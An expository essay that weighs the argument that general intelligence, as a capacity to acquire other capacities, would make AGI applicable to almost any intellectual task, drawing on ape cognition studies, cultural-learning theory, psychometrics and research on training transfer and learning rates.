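# General intelligence as a capacity to acquire other capacities, and how far it would make AGI applicable to intellectual tasks

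## The argument, step by step

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and solve problems in many domains, including ones nobody prepared the learner for. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be a machine with that capacity. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, contrasts AGI with narrow systems, which translate, predict protein structures or play a game well but cannot apply what they have learned to anything else. It adds that researchers have no agreed test for whether a machine has reached AGI.

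Much of the interest in AGI rests on an argument that David Klotz states in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026). He calls general intelligence a "meta-capability", or "a capacity that enhances the ability to acquire other capabilities". Whoever has it can learn new skills, invent technologies and solve unfamiliar problems. A machine with general intelligence would therefore be, in principle, "applicable to virtually any intellectual challenge".

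Klotz presents this argument as part of the intuitive case for the value of general intelligence, but does not advocate it. He grants that general intelligence confers "extraordinary instrumental power", then asks whether it helps a species survive. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years without it. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has acquired, mostly in the last century, several means of destroying itself. But whether general intelligence helps a species survive is a separate question from how widely it applies, since a capacity can apply to almost every intellectual task and still destroy its owner. Klotz's worry even depends on that breadth, because he thinks the danger comes from the same abstract reasoning yielding both quantum physics and nuclear arsenals.

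Klotz's other reservation is closer to the argument. He denies that intelligence is a property that a mind carries unchanged from one setting to another. On his "situative" view, to call someone intelligent is to make a "thick evaluation" of their behaviour in context, a judgement that both describes and appraises, as "brave" and "tactless" do. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) finds similar contextual accounts in AI as early as Joseph Weizenbaum's work of 1976. This view is hard to reconcile with the term "meta-capability", which Klotz himself defines as a capacity, though perhaps he offers the term only for the people he is about to criticise. On the situative view, nobody can say what a system is applicable to without also saying in what circumstances, and with what materials and help.

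### Five premises

Suppose that a firm has just hired an accountant. She has a degree and a few years' experience, but she has never seen this firm's ledgers or dealt with its branch in Portugal. The office also has a tax program, which fills in the standard domestic return in a few minutes and does nothing else. Her manager says that the firm could put her to almost any desk job in the building, because she learns fast. That is Klotz's argument on a small scale. For AGI, it needs five premises:

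1. Some capacity helps its owner acquire many different skills.
2. This capacity is distinct from the skills it yields.
3. An AGI would have this capacity.
4. Almost all intellectual tasks lie within the AGI's reach.
5. The means of learning those tasks are available to it.

The conclusion is that an AGI could be applied to almost any intellectual task.

A skill, in premise 1, is the ability to do one kind of task, such as reconciling a bank statement. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, illustrate the premise with racket sports: someone who has learned tennis learns badminton more quickly, and squash more quickly still. Psychologists and engineers call this transfer, an improvement on one task that results from training on another. Racket sports are similar to one another, however, while premise 1 is about many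 different skills. The "capacity" may also be several capacities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists learning among the abilities of an AGI and divides it into kinds, including forming concepts, learning from rewards and learning by watching others. The argument still works in that case, provided that the capacities together are broad enough.

François Chollet defends premise 2 in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence". According to Juliani and colleagues, if two agents reach the same proficiency at a new task, the more intelligent is the one that needed less experience, knowledge or built-in advantage. For example, two trainees may earn the same mark in a bookkeeping exam, one after a week of study and the other after a year. Their marks show equal skill, but by this definition the one who studied for a week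 is more intelligent, provided both started with the same knowledge and built-in advantages.

Premise 3 is true by definition if general intelligence is the meta-capability and an AGI is a machine with general intelligence. Whether a particular machine is an AGI is still an empirical question.

The conclusion does not follow from these three premises. Suppose a machine can learn any bookkeeping system, any board game and any European language within a day, but makes no progress in geometry or in judging whether a client is lying, however long it trains. It has a capacity that helps it acquire many different skills and is distinct from those skills. Premises 1 to 3 allow for such a machine, because "many" does not mean "almost all".

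The argument therefore needs premise 4. A system's reach is the set of tasks it could learn given enough data, time and computation. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that no system can have unlimited reach, citing the "no free lunch" results of learning theory. These results show that all learning algorithms have the same expected error when their performance is averaged, with equal weight, over every possible rule linking a given set of inputs to a set of outputs, because whatever an algorithm gains on some rules it loses on others. A learner does well on real problems only through an inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards some patterns over others. So anyone who claims that a system learns "in general" has assumed some structured range of tasks.

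This is a good objection to "any task whatever", but a much weaker one to premise 4, since nearly all the rules in that average are patternless tables that nobody would call an intellectual task. Anyone defending the premise still has to say which tasks count. Kenny ran into the same difficulty in *The Origin of the Soul*, a Gifford lecture, where he defined the mind as "the capacity to acquire intellectual abilities" and immediately admitted that this does not get us very far without a definition of "intellectual". If intellectual tasks are defined as the ones a general intelligence can learn, premise 4 is trivially true. If they are the tasks that people do with their minds, from translation to proving theorems, the premise is a substantive claim that could be false.

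Premise 5 concerns the data, feedback, time and computation needed to acquire a skill. It is easy to miss because definitions of general intelligence tend to assume that these are available. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and deploy competencies in any domain "given sufficient time and information". Under this definition, the accountant counts as able to learn the Portuguese accounts even if the branch never sends them. But the firm cannot use her for this work until she has the ledgers, someone to point out her mistakes, and enough weeks before the filing date.

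Feedback is hard to supply to a machine that is meant to learn many different tasks. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2018) asked what reward would make a reinforcement learner, a program that adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, competent in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots. He saw these as separate tasks, with no single task to train on. Language models have since weakened the example, because learning to predict text gives a model some skill in both chemistry and Greek. Juliani and colleagues already cited GPT-3, a language model that adapted to language tasks without explicit training on them. Controlling the tennis robot is still a problem for text prediction. People also supply much of what models need in order to learn, and this help goes uncounted. IEEE cites an assessment that current models still depend on people to formulate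 the problem, choose the architecture and prepare the training data.

The conclusion follows directly from premises 4 and 5. Premises 1 to 3 serve to make premise 4 believable. A manager who has watched the accountant learn payroll, then the consolidated accounts, then Portuguese sales tax will expect her to cope with whatever comes next, because a single capacity seems to explain all three successes. The manager is extrapolating from tasks the accountant has learned to tasks she has not tried, which is reliable only to the extent that the new tasks resemble the old ones.

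### Learning a task and doing it

Being able to do a task is different from being able to learn it, and a system can have either ability without the other. On her first morning, a new accountant cannot file her firm's domestic return because she does not know where the figures are. A tax program can file it once a clerk has typed them in. In a month the accountant will be able to file that return and probably the firm's Portuguese one too, while the program will still do only what it did before.

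Aristotle draws this distinction in *On the Soul*, where he says we call a man a "knower" in three senses. He may be one merely because human beings can know things. He may have learned grammar, so that he can use it at will if nothing outside prevents him. Or he may be using it now, which Aristotle considers knowing in the most proper sense. Moving from the first sense to the second takes instruction, but moving from the second to the third takes no further learning. Klotz's argument starts from a capacity to learn, before any instruction, and reaches a conclusion about using knowledge.

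Drexler draws the same distinction for modern AI. We call a child intelligent because the child can learn, and a senior expert intelligent because the expert can solve hard problems. In principle, the expert could keep solving them even if the brain lost its capacity to learn. Learning and competence are thus "dissociable components of intelligence". They are routinely separated in machine learning, where developers first train the software and then apply it. Drexler concludes that general learning is distinct from universal competence, and that people who define superintelligence as outperforming everyone at everything are describing competence.

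Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI along two axes. One axis separates AI that can learn to do tasks from AI that can do them out of the box. The other is scope: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. OpenAI's charter, with its "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is about doing, and its scope is work that people pay for. Klotz's formulation is about learning, and its scope is nearly all intellectual tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that even human intelligence is general, but one can use their axes without agreeing. They also point out that a definition based on learning has an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, while a definition based on doing requires an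 ever-growing number of benchmarks.

If we define AGI by what it can do, Klotz's argument needs neither a premise about learning nor the meta-capability. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) reports that popular discussion most often takes AGI to be a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, at the level of a competent human. Such a system is applicable to all those tasks by definition. A collection of narrow programs, with one for tax, one for translation and so on, could satisfy the definition without being able to learn anything. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* counts this as a weakness, because very large collections of narrow capabilities can approximate the definition and still lack whatever the people using it were after.

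Such definitions also leave the standard of comparison open. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that their decisive weakness is the unspecified word "human", which lets a claimant choose a favourable reference class, such as trainee accountants rather than the partners who sign audits. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) is more careful. It specifies a large collection of tasks that test particular cognitive abilities and uses well-educated individuals as its yardstick. It leaves out specialised know-how of economic value, so a machine could meet the definition and still have to learn the job, as a new accountant does. A pass therefore does not directly predict how much work the system could automate.

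*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* also describes a learning definition, on which an AGI can learn any intellectual task that people can, given a fair amount of practice. This definition retains the meta-capability, but it makes premise 4 true by definition, at least for tasks that humans can learn. Doubts about what an AGI can learn then become doubts about whether a given machine is an AGI. If "AGI" just means a machine with general intelligence, as above, premise 4 remains open to evidence.

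### Three strengths of "applicable"

The word "applicable" is also ambiguous. In the weakest sense, the accountant is applicable to the firm's yearly tax return if she could learn to do it, given enough time and teaching. Premise 4 already amounts to this, and Klotz's "in principle" suggests he means nothing stronger. In this sense she is probably applicable to reading Hittite as well, and a machine that needed centuries of practice would be applicable to the tax return. There is some precedent for such a machine. Juliani and colleagues put the training data of leading image classifiers and Go programs at the equivalent of decades or even centuries of human experience, far more than people need for the same tasks.

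An employer wants something stronger, that she can learn to prepare the return to a useful standard at an acceptable cost. If the training takes six weeks and the firm files one return a year, an outside adviser may be cheaper, even though she has the capacity to learn. The standard required depends on the task, since a wrong figure that leaves an internal memo useful may bring a fine on a tax return. Premise 5 and skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a learner gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, matter most here. This stronger claim also matters to anyone who expects AGI to do the world's intellectual work, and premise 4 alone does not establish it.

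The claim that she does the return better than a specialised tool is stronger still. None of the five premises supports it, and for the standard domestic return it is probably false. Goldfeder and colleagues think that the specialist normally does better. A system that spends limited capacity and computation on one task can usually get further with it than a system that must also cover unrelated tasks. Training on several tasks at once can also cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks compete for the same capacity and performance drops. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting protein structure through training and design choices specific to that problem. One famous success does not show how often the specialist does better, and they allow that a general system might keep up by forming specialised parts inside itself.

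Losing to the specialist may not matter much, though, because the accountant can use the tax program. She runs it on the domestic return, sees that the Portuguese branch does not fit its forms, and works that part out herself. Drexler similarly imagines advanced AI as a growing range of services, including the service of developing new ones. A general learner could be second best at every task that has a specialised tool and still be useful for nearly all of them, if it can choose the right tool, and build one where none exists, at a price somebody is willing to pay.

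## Humans compared with other apes

Humans are the main evidence for premise 1, that some capacity helps its owner acquire many different skills. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. Humans have neither instinct, but they can look at both structures and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb of supports inside it. They have also built skyscrapers and sent probes to other planets. Their ancestors never had to do anything similar, so natural selection cannot have prepared them for each of these tasks separately.

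Chimpanzees do none of this, although they share most of our DNA and have brains about a third the size of ours. Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, argue from this comparison that different skills share cognitive subproblems, smaller pieces of mental work that recur in many tasks. Humans surpass chimpanzees at shipbuilding, smithing, spear-fighting and proving theorems. If these activities had nothing in common, the argument goes, evolution would have had to improve us at each of them separately, and it had no occasion to. Instead, some set of changes made our ancestors better at the shared subproblems, and so at every task that contains them. There may have been many such changes, including new mental algorithms, improvements to old ones and a larger brain, so the hypothesis does not require a single "general intelligence" organ.

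### Shared subproblems

Captaining a ship and working at a forge both involve building long plans out of short, practised routines and correcting one's movements while making them. Someone who has heard of the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum may notice this, but an ancient Greek would have seen little in common between the two trades, since most knowledge about ships is useless at a forge. If humans have a better cortex and cerebellum than chimpanzees, that could explain why they are better at both trades. The example is admittedly grossly simplified. At least one of these shared skills can also hardly be what sets humans apart, because chimpanzees correct their movements very well when swinging through trees.

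The same writers argue that tasks have more in common than even informed people can now see. Learning about the cortex and the cerebellum raised our estimate of how much smithing and captaincy have in common. Nobody fully understands how the brain learns so many domains, so some of what those domains share must still be unknown. Further discoveries will therefore raise our estimate again, and since we can foresee this, we should raise it now.

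The last step is sound, because probability theory requires a person's current probability for a claim to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.4 probability that the two trades share most of their mental work, and she expects the next decade of neuroscience to change that to either 0.6 or 0.2. If she thinks these outcomes are equally likely, the average is 0.4 and she has nothing to revise. If she thinks the rise has a 70 per cent chance, the average is 0.48, and she should raise her probability to that now.

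It is not clear, however, that a rise is the more likely outcome. One earlier revision is little evidence, and at least one other went in the opposite direction. Some people seriously expected that only a general intelligence could play Go better than any human, but AlphaGo did so without being one. Our ignorance of how the brain learns many domains points to undiscovered similarities only if similarities explain the learning, which is in dispute. There may also be undiscovered differences. The argument is a good reason not to judge by appearances, as the Greek does with ships and anvils, but it gives no reason to keep adjusting upwards once that mistake is corrected.

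*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example of how one piece of learning could serve many tasks. Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises separate routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on the routes she has memorised, since Beth has to spend time planning. But Beth can drive to places she has never been, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps even design the streets of another town.

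According to the supplement, nobody has a mature formal theory of what makes Beth's kind of learning more general. Loosely, an intelligence is more general if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, but there is no agreed way to measure that range. Premise 1 is vague for the same reason. Without a way to count skills, we cannot say whether fighting with a spear and fighting with a sword are two skills or one, so "many different skills" means only that the skills look different to us.

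### Apes and young children on the same tests

Beth also needed somebody to have surveyed the town and drawn the map. According to the main rival explanation, humans came to do so much in the same way, because they learn from one another unusually well and so can use what earlier generations found out.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this cultural explanation against a "general intelligence hypothesis", the idea that larger brains make humans better at every kind of mental operation. If that hypothesis were true, young children should outdo apes on both physical and social problems. If culture were the explanation, children who had not yet started school should be roughly level with apes on physical problems but already ahead on social ones.

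The subjects were 106 chimpanzees from two African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each worked through a set of sixteen tasks, which took three to five hours. Ten tasks were physical, such as tracking a reward while the experimenter moved it, and six were social. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for each domain and for some of the tasks.

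| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical domain** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to get a reward out of reach | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Working out from a noise where a reward is | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **Social domain** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Gesturing to obtain a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

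Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results support the cultural explanation but not the general one. The overall pattern is what they predicted, but the children's social advantage is less uniform than the averages suggest. The social score is the mean of three scales, one of which consists only of the demonstration task, with three trials. Without that scale, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20.

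The children also did better than both ape species on three of the four tasks about causes, all but the one with the stick. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the distinctively human ability may be a general grasp of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts and wishes. Reasoning about hidden causes would then be a shared subproblem of the kind the alignment writers have in mind, since a smith and a physician both have to reason about things they cannot see.

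This experiment is also hard to use against premise 1 because, apart from the demonstrations, its tasks mostly measured what the subjects could already do, whereas premise 1 is about what they could learn. A toddler who tracks hidden rewards only as well as an adult chimpanzee may go on to learn geometry. Herrmann and colleagues reasonably chose children young enough that schooling had not yet changed their abilities, but by that age a general capacity to learn would have had little time to have much effect. The battery also probably misses much of what makes human learning unusual, since monkeys performed comparably to apes in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports the same of ravens.

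Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, reject the comparison altogether. They argue that in this experiment and eight others, the apes and children differed in so many ways besides species that nobody can tell what caused the results. The apes lived in institutions and took the tests in cages, while the children came from ordinary homes, where people had been pointing things out to them since birth. The apes' ages also ranged from 3 to 21 years. In an earlier study of pointing, the two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children, though two is a very small sample.

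Not all of these differences could explain the result. If being caged made it harder for the chimpanzees to follow a gaze, it should also have made it harder to find food under a cup, yet they matched the children on the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues also had the children face the experimenter through a Plexiglas window, as some of the apes did. Upbringing is the more serious problem, because years of being shown things by people would help specifically with social tasks that people set. It is also unclear which way captivity biases the results. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, note that early trauma can harm an ape's social development, while contact with humans seems to improve some abilities. They also describe wide agreement that apes have cultures, so the cultural explanation has to rest on how much human cultures accumulate.

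### Lost explorers and cassava

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans struggle to survive alone in the wild and owe their success to the culture that groups have built up over generations. European explorers repeatedly starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich tells Dwarkesh Patel about a case in Australia where the explorers' camels escaped and did well. Camels can smell distant water and detoxify plants in their stomachs, while people have come to rely on culture for such tasks.

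Henrich's best example is bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. Rinsing it improves the taste but leaves poison that accumulates in the body over years. South American peoples developed a long procedure that makes it safe. When the plant reached Africa, people there began eating it without the full procedure and fell ill. Henrich says the procedure could evolve without anyone understanding it, because families that processed the root more thoroughly were healthier and had more children, and their neighbours copied them. He calls the result of such copying and improvement across a population a "collective brain". In *Joseph Henrich on Cultural Evolution, WEIRD Societies*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, he says that larger and better connected populations tend to have more sophisticated tools.

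He adds that individual humans are not clearly better than chimpanzees at raw mental work. When digits flash briefly on a screen, a trained chimpanzee can often recall their order better than a person can. Collins (2016), in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, repeats this evidence but indicates he would dispute the conclusion.

The lost explorers show that a clever adult cannot, in a few months, replace knowledge that took centuries to accumulate. Premise 5 did not hold for them, because they had neither the time nor the teachers. Their deaths are therefore not evidence that they lacked a capacity to learn many things. If they had been born among the local foragers, they would presumably have learned to find food there, whereas a chimpanzee raised in the same camp would not have learned to process cassava.

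It is less clear what this learning consists of. Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, are sympathetic to Henrich's thesis but complain that he never defines "cultural learning" well enough to separate humans from other animals. Young rats also actively learn from others, since they seek out a feeding adult and eat what it eats. Henrich also emphasizes people's tendency to copy the old, the successful and the majority. Clarke and Heyes think this usually needs no special faculty, because these people attract attention and others can then learn from them through ordinary associative learning, which works for any subject matter. They also suggest that some of our ways of learning from others are cultural products, which children pick up from the people around them. If so, part of the human meta-capability would come from outside the individual brain.

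Other researchers combine the two explanations. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* holds that a population of people of fairly weak intelligence, inventing and selecting ideas over generations, can produce better techniques than any genius could. But inventing and selecting ideas still takes individual intelligence. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, propose that a species that evolves to learn better from others also gets better at learning alone. They found that in zoos, Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than Bornean ones. This fits their proposal, though the two species may differ in many other ways. Klotz counts cumulative cultural learning as part of general intelligence.

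Premise 1 holds under either explanation, because a capacity to learn from other people helps a person acquire smithing, navigation and algebra, just as a capacity to solve shared subproblems would. The explanations differ in what else the learner needs. If Henrich is right, a person can readily learn what someone nearby already knows, but will make slow progress beyond it without a large community.

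### A machine that can read

If people get most of their skills from others, a machine could become more widely skilled than any person without being cleverer, by learning well from what people have written. It can read far more of this than a person could in a lifetime. Patel argued to Henrich that machines could copy all their knowledge without raising and teaching children, and that billions of them could share what they learned.

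Henrich found the idea interesting and said he had no strong opinions, but he had several worries. Many innovations began as copying errors or chance meetings, and wars, bad weather and pandemics force societies to try new things. A very uniform population of machines might lack this variety. Patel replied that one could deliberately run many different versions, and Henrich agreed that this might help. But this reply applies to a population of machines. A single machine that has read everything has the products of the collective brain, which is different from having the process that made them.

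Much of what people know is also missing from books. Hadza foragers in Tanzania make good bows, but they could tell researchers little about other woods and materials, and did not understand the importance of the wood's compression. In the foraging societies that anthropologists have studied, hunters are strongest and fastest in their early twenties but hunt best between 36 and 40, because they have so much to learn about animals and their tracks.

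Written recipes may also leave out the reasons for their steps. A machine could repeat the steps for preparing cassava, but it would need to experiment with a poisonous root that nobody had described. It might then do much better than the cassava growers did, since a chemist can measure cyanide directly instead of relying on illnesses observed over generations. But the machine would need a sample and a laboratory, as a chemist does.

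### Generality without human-level performance

Although humans are the only species known to learn so widely, comparing them with other apes gives no reason to equate general intelligence with human-level performance. Evolution added whatever makes humans general to an animal that already had specialised abilities for walking, throwing stones and outwitting its rivals. A machine might have the general part without these abilities. It could then learn a far wider range of domains than a chimpanzee and still be worse than an ordinary person at most of them.

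An AGI could be more general than humans. People write computer programs with brains that evolved for life on the savannah, which is probably one reason they make so many mistakes. A machine that could redesign itself might add a faculty made for programming, and others for subjects that people find hard to learn. There would still be some problems that no mind could solve.

Generality and skill at each task therefore both come in degrees, and a system can be high on one and low on the other. Deep Blue played superhuman chess but could not play checkers. A machine that could learn bookkeeping, Greek and carpentry without preparation would still have Klotz's meta-capability, even if it learned all three rather badly.

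## What people's test scores and training show

If some capacity helps people acquire many different skills, people who do well at one thing should tend to do well at others, and they do. Pupils with high marks in French tend to have high marks in mathematics, and adults with large vocabularies tend to be good at puzzles made of shapes. But practising one of these skills rarely improves another. The correlations seem to support premise 1, while the effects of practice suggest that people must learn each skill separately.

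### Spearman's general factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman studied such correlations in schoolchildren's marks in 1904. French and English marks had a correlation of 0.67, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring 0.67 gives 0.45, so English marks account for about 45 per cent of the variance in French marks, which measures how widely those marks spread around their average. People sometimes misread the correlation as 67 per cent, which exaggerates how well one subject predicts the other.

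Spearman could predict French better from a single score that drew on all the subjects. This score had a correlation of 0.88 with French, so it accounted for 77 per cent of the variance. It measures the general factor, or *g*. If *g* is the only thing that French and English have in common, the correlation between them must equal the product of their correlations with *g*. French and English have a correlation of 0.67, so English should have a correlation of about 0.76 with *g*, because 0.88 × 0.76 is 0.67. A third subject that has a correlation of 0.60 with *g* should then correlate at 0.53 with French and 0.46 with English.

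Real marks could easily fail to fit this pattern. When they roughly fit it, one number per pupil summarises most of what the subjects share, but this does not show that a single thing in the pupils' heads produces the correlations.

### Why the scores rise together

Spearman thought people had one underlying ability, which he compared to a mental energy that they bring to every task. This ability would be a meta-capability only if it also helped people learn. Someone with more energy might, like a rested pupil, only perform better on the day of the test.

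Raymond Cattell's investment theory gives learning a larger part. Cattell distinguished fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, the knowledge and skills they have already learned. People invest fluid ability in acquiring crystallised ability. As *The Role of Prior Knowledge and Intelligence in Gaining from a Training* summarises the theory, people with higher intelligence scores make more use of opportunities to learn and so accumulate more knowledge for later problems. On this theory, French and English marks rise together because the same fluid ability helped the pupil learn both. This explanation is the closest to Klotz's meta-capability, because fluid ability is distinct from the many skills it helps people acquire.

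Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that the correlations could also arise without any common cause. In their "mutualism" model, each ability helps the others grow. A larger vocabulary makes arguments easier to follow, for example, and following arguments teaches new words. With only two abilities, the levels that a person finally reaches are:

x₁ = K₁ + M·x₂  
x₂ = K₂ + M·x₁

K is the level an ability would reach by itself, and M is the strength of the help it gets from the other. Suppose that K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary by the same amount among people. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is then 2M/(1 + M²), which is 0.55 when M is 0.3. With more abilities helping one another in this way, a psychologist could extract a sizable *g* from the scores even though the people have no general ability.

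Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) also does without one. They argue that every test requires several mental processes. Some deal only with words or only with shapes, while others, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions, are needed for almost every test. Test scores correlate because different tests require some of the same processes. Someone who is weak in one of these shared processes will do badly on many tests, however strong she is in the rest. On this theory *g* summarises test scores without causing them, much as a price index summarises prices.

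The shared processes could still together make up a meta-capability, provided that people need them for learning as well as for taking tests, because premise 1 allows for several capacities. Mutualism is harder to reconcile with premise 2. Under mutualism, each skill makes others easier to acquire, as reading does, but no further capacity underlies them.

### Practice at one thing to improve another

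These theories predict different effects of training. If *g* reflects a fixed ability, years of studying French may improve only a person's French without changing that ability. In the two-ability model, a lasting improvement in one ability eventually improves the other by 0.3 times as much.

Teachers once defended Latin by saying that it strengthened the mind in general. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this sort of claim in 1901. In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and then judged figures of other sizes and shapes. They improved a good deal at the rectangles, but much less, and less reliably, at the other figures. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two contain the same elements.

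Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between closely related tasks, from far transfer. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give the example of someone who studies algebra. An improvement in her geometry would be near transfer, and an improvement in her Chinese would be far transfer. They combined fourteen meta-analyses, covering 332 samples and almost 22,000 people. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the precise ones. They found that training did produce near transfer. The table gives some of their results for far transfer in standard deviations, where 0.1 equals 1.5 IQ points.

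| Training | All control groups, uncorrected | Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Working memory, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| All kinds of training | 0.12 | 0.00 |

An active control group spends the same period on some other activity, while a passive one only takes the tests. Passive groups are a poor comparison because people who know they are in training may try harder or expect to do better. The control groups do not explain the whole difference, because the figures on the right also correct for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often. Gobet and Sala estimate this bias at 0.05 to 0.10. Their corrected figure for chess rests on only three samples.

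Au and colleagues found no meaningful difference between active and passive controls. Gobet and Sala object that this analysis combined meta-analyses that shared some experiments, and mixed near with far transfer. They also argue that many "active" groups were not active enough. One laboratory in Padua reported unusually large benefits from memory training, but its control groups often only filled in questionnaires about their lives.

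Other reviewers are less categorical. *Training Willpower* counts sixteen meta-analyses of cognitive training, of which ten found near transfer and four found far transfer. But it defines far transfer broadly enough to include the effect of memory training on a test of resisting distraction. Even taken at face value, the uncorrected average of 0.12 standard deviations is less than two IQ points.

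These results count against the claim that chess lessons make people cleverer, but they do little to weaken premise 1. A capacity can help someone learn chess, the violin and bookkeeping without growing when she practises them. The accountant may have used one capacity to learn both payroll and Portuguese sales tax, and still be no quicker to learn the next unrelated task. If anything, the results support premise 2, because they show that skill can grow a great deal while whatever *g* reflects stays the same. They are harder for mutualism to explain, though its defenders can answer that abilities help one another over years of childhood, while most training programmes are short.

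### What schooling adds

School, which lasts for years and trains many skills at once, seems to raise IQ. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, in different areas at different times, which created something close to an experiment. Over 100,000 men later took an intelligence test for military service. According to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, their scores implied a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of school.

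Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined such studies in a 2018 meta-analysis of 42 data sets and over 600,000 people. They estimated that a year of education adds roughly one to five points. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* breaks this down into 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for an extra year of higher education.

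The last of these figures is the least certain. It comes from comparing people who had the same score on an earlier test but then got different amounts of education. Because tests measure ability with some error, two people with the same score may not have been equally able. If the abler one is more likely to go to university, her advantage will look like an effect of going there. The studies of school entry and of reforms like Norway's avoid most of this problem, because birthdays and districts determined who got more schooling. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic differences as another substitute for an experiment, and found that intelligence and education each increase the other. Its estimate for a year of schooling works out at about 2.4 points.

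But a higher IQ score need not mean a greater capacity to learn. School is mainly meant to teach particular knowledge and skills, as *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out. Knowledge can also improve reasoning by supplying better strategies, and pupils may simply get better at taking tests. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* examined whether education was linked to general ability or to particular skills, in people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten varied tests at 70. More education was associated with higher scores on particular tests, but not through *g*. If that holds for schooling generally, school leaves people with a broad collection of skills but may do little for any separate capacity to acquire more.

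### Do people learn at the same speed?

The evidence so far mostly concerns what people can do, but a meta-capability should show in how they learn. Many psychologists include learning in their definitions of intelligence. *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* quotes Linda Gottfredson's definition, which includes the ability to "learn quickly and learn from experience". Both Chollet and Juliani et al. go further and treat learning efficiency as the measure of intelligence.

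Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, set out to discover why some students learn faster than others. They had records of nearly 7,000 people, from elementary school to college, who had practised mathematics, science or languages with educational software. The 27 datasets held 1.3 million attempts at small tasks. The software gave feedback on mistakes, and the records showed which small skill each task required. For each learner and skill, the researchers fitted a straight line:

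log odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

The model uses the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. The starting level and learning rate could vary by learner and by skill.

Learners started at very different levels. Those at the 25th percentile got about 55 per cent of answers right at first, and those at the 75th got 75 per cent. At the average learning rate, the weaker starters needed about 13 attempts to reach 80 per cent, the researchers' threshold for mastery, and the stronger ones needed about four. Differences in learning rate mattered far less. From an average start, a learner at the 25th percentile for speed needed about eight attempts and one at the 75th needed about seven. In The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner*, Koedinger compared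 watching children learn to watching the finish line of a marathon with staggered starts, where the first to arrive may not be the fastest.

Other data show the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, found it among more than 15,000 geometry students, although all three work for the company that makes the software the students used. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found that college students with weak mathematics started behind in chemistry but learned it at nearly the same rate as the others. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* studied a rather different kind of learning, the unconscious learning of movement sequences, and found no one who was consistently faster at it, though the same people differed reliably in working memory.

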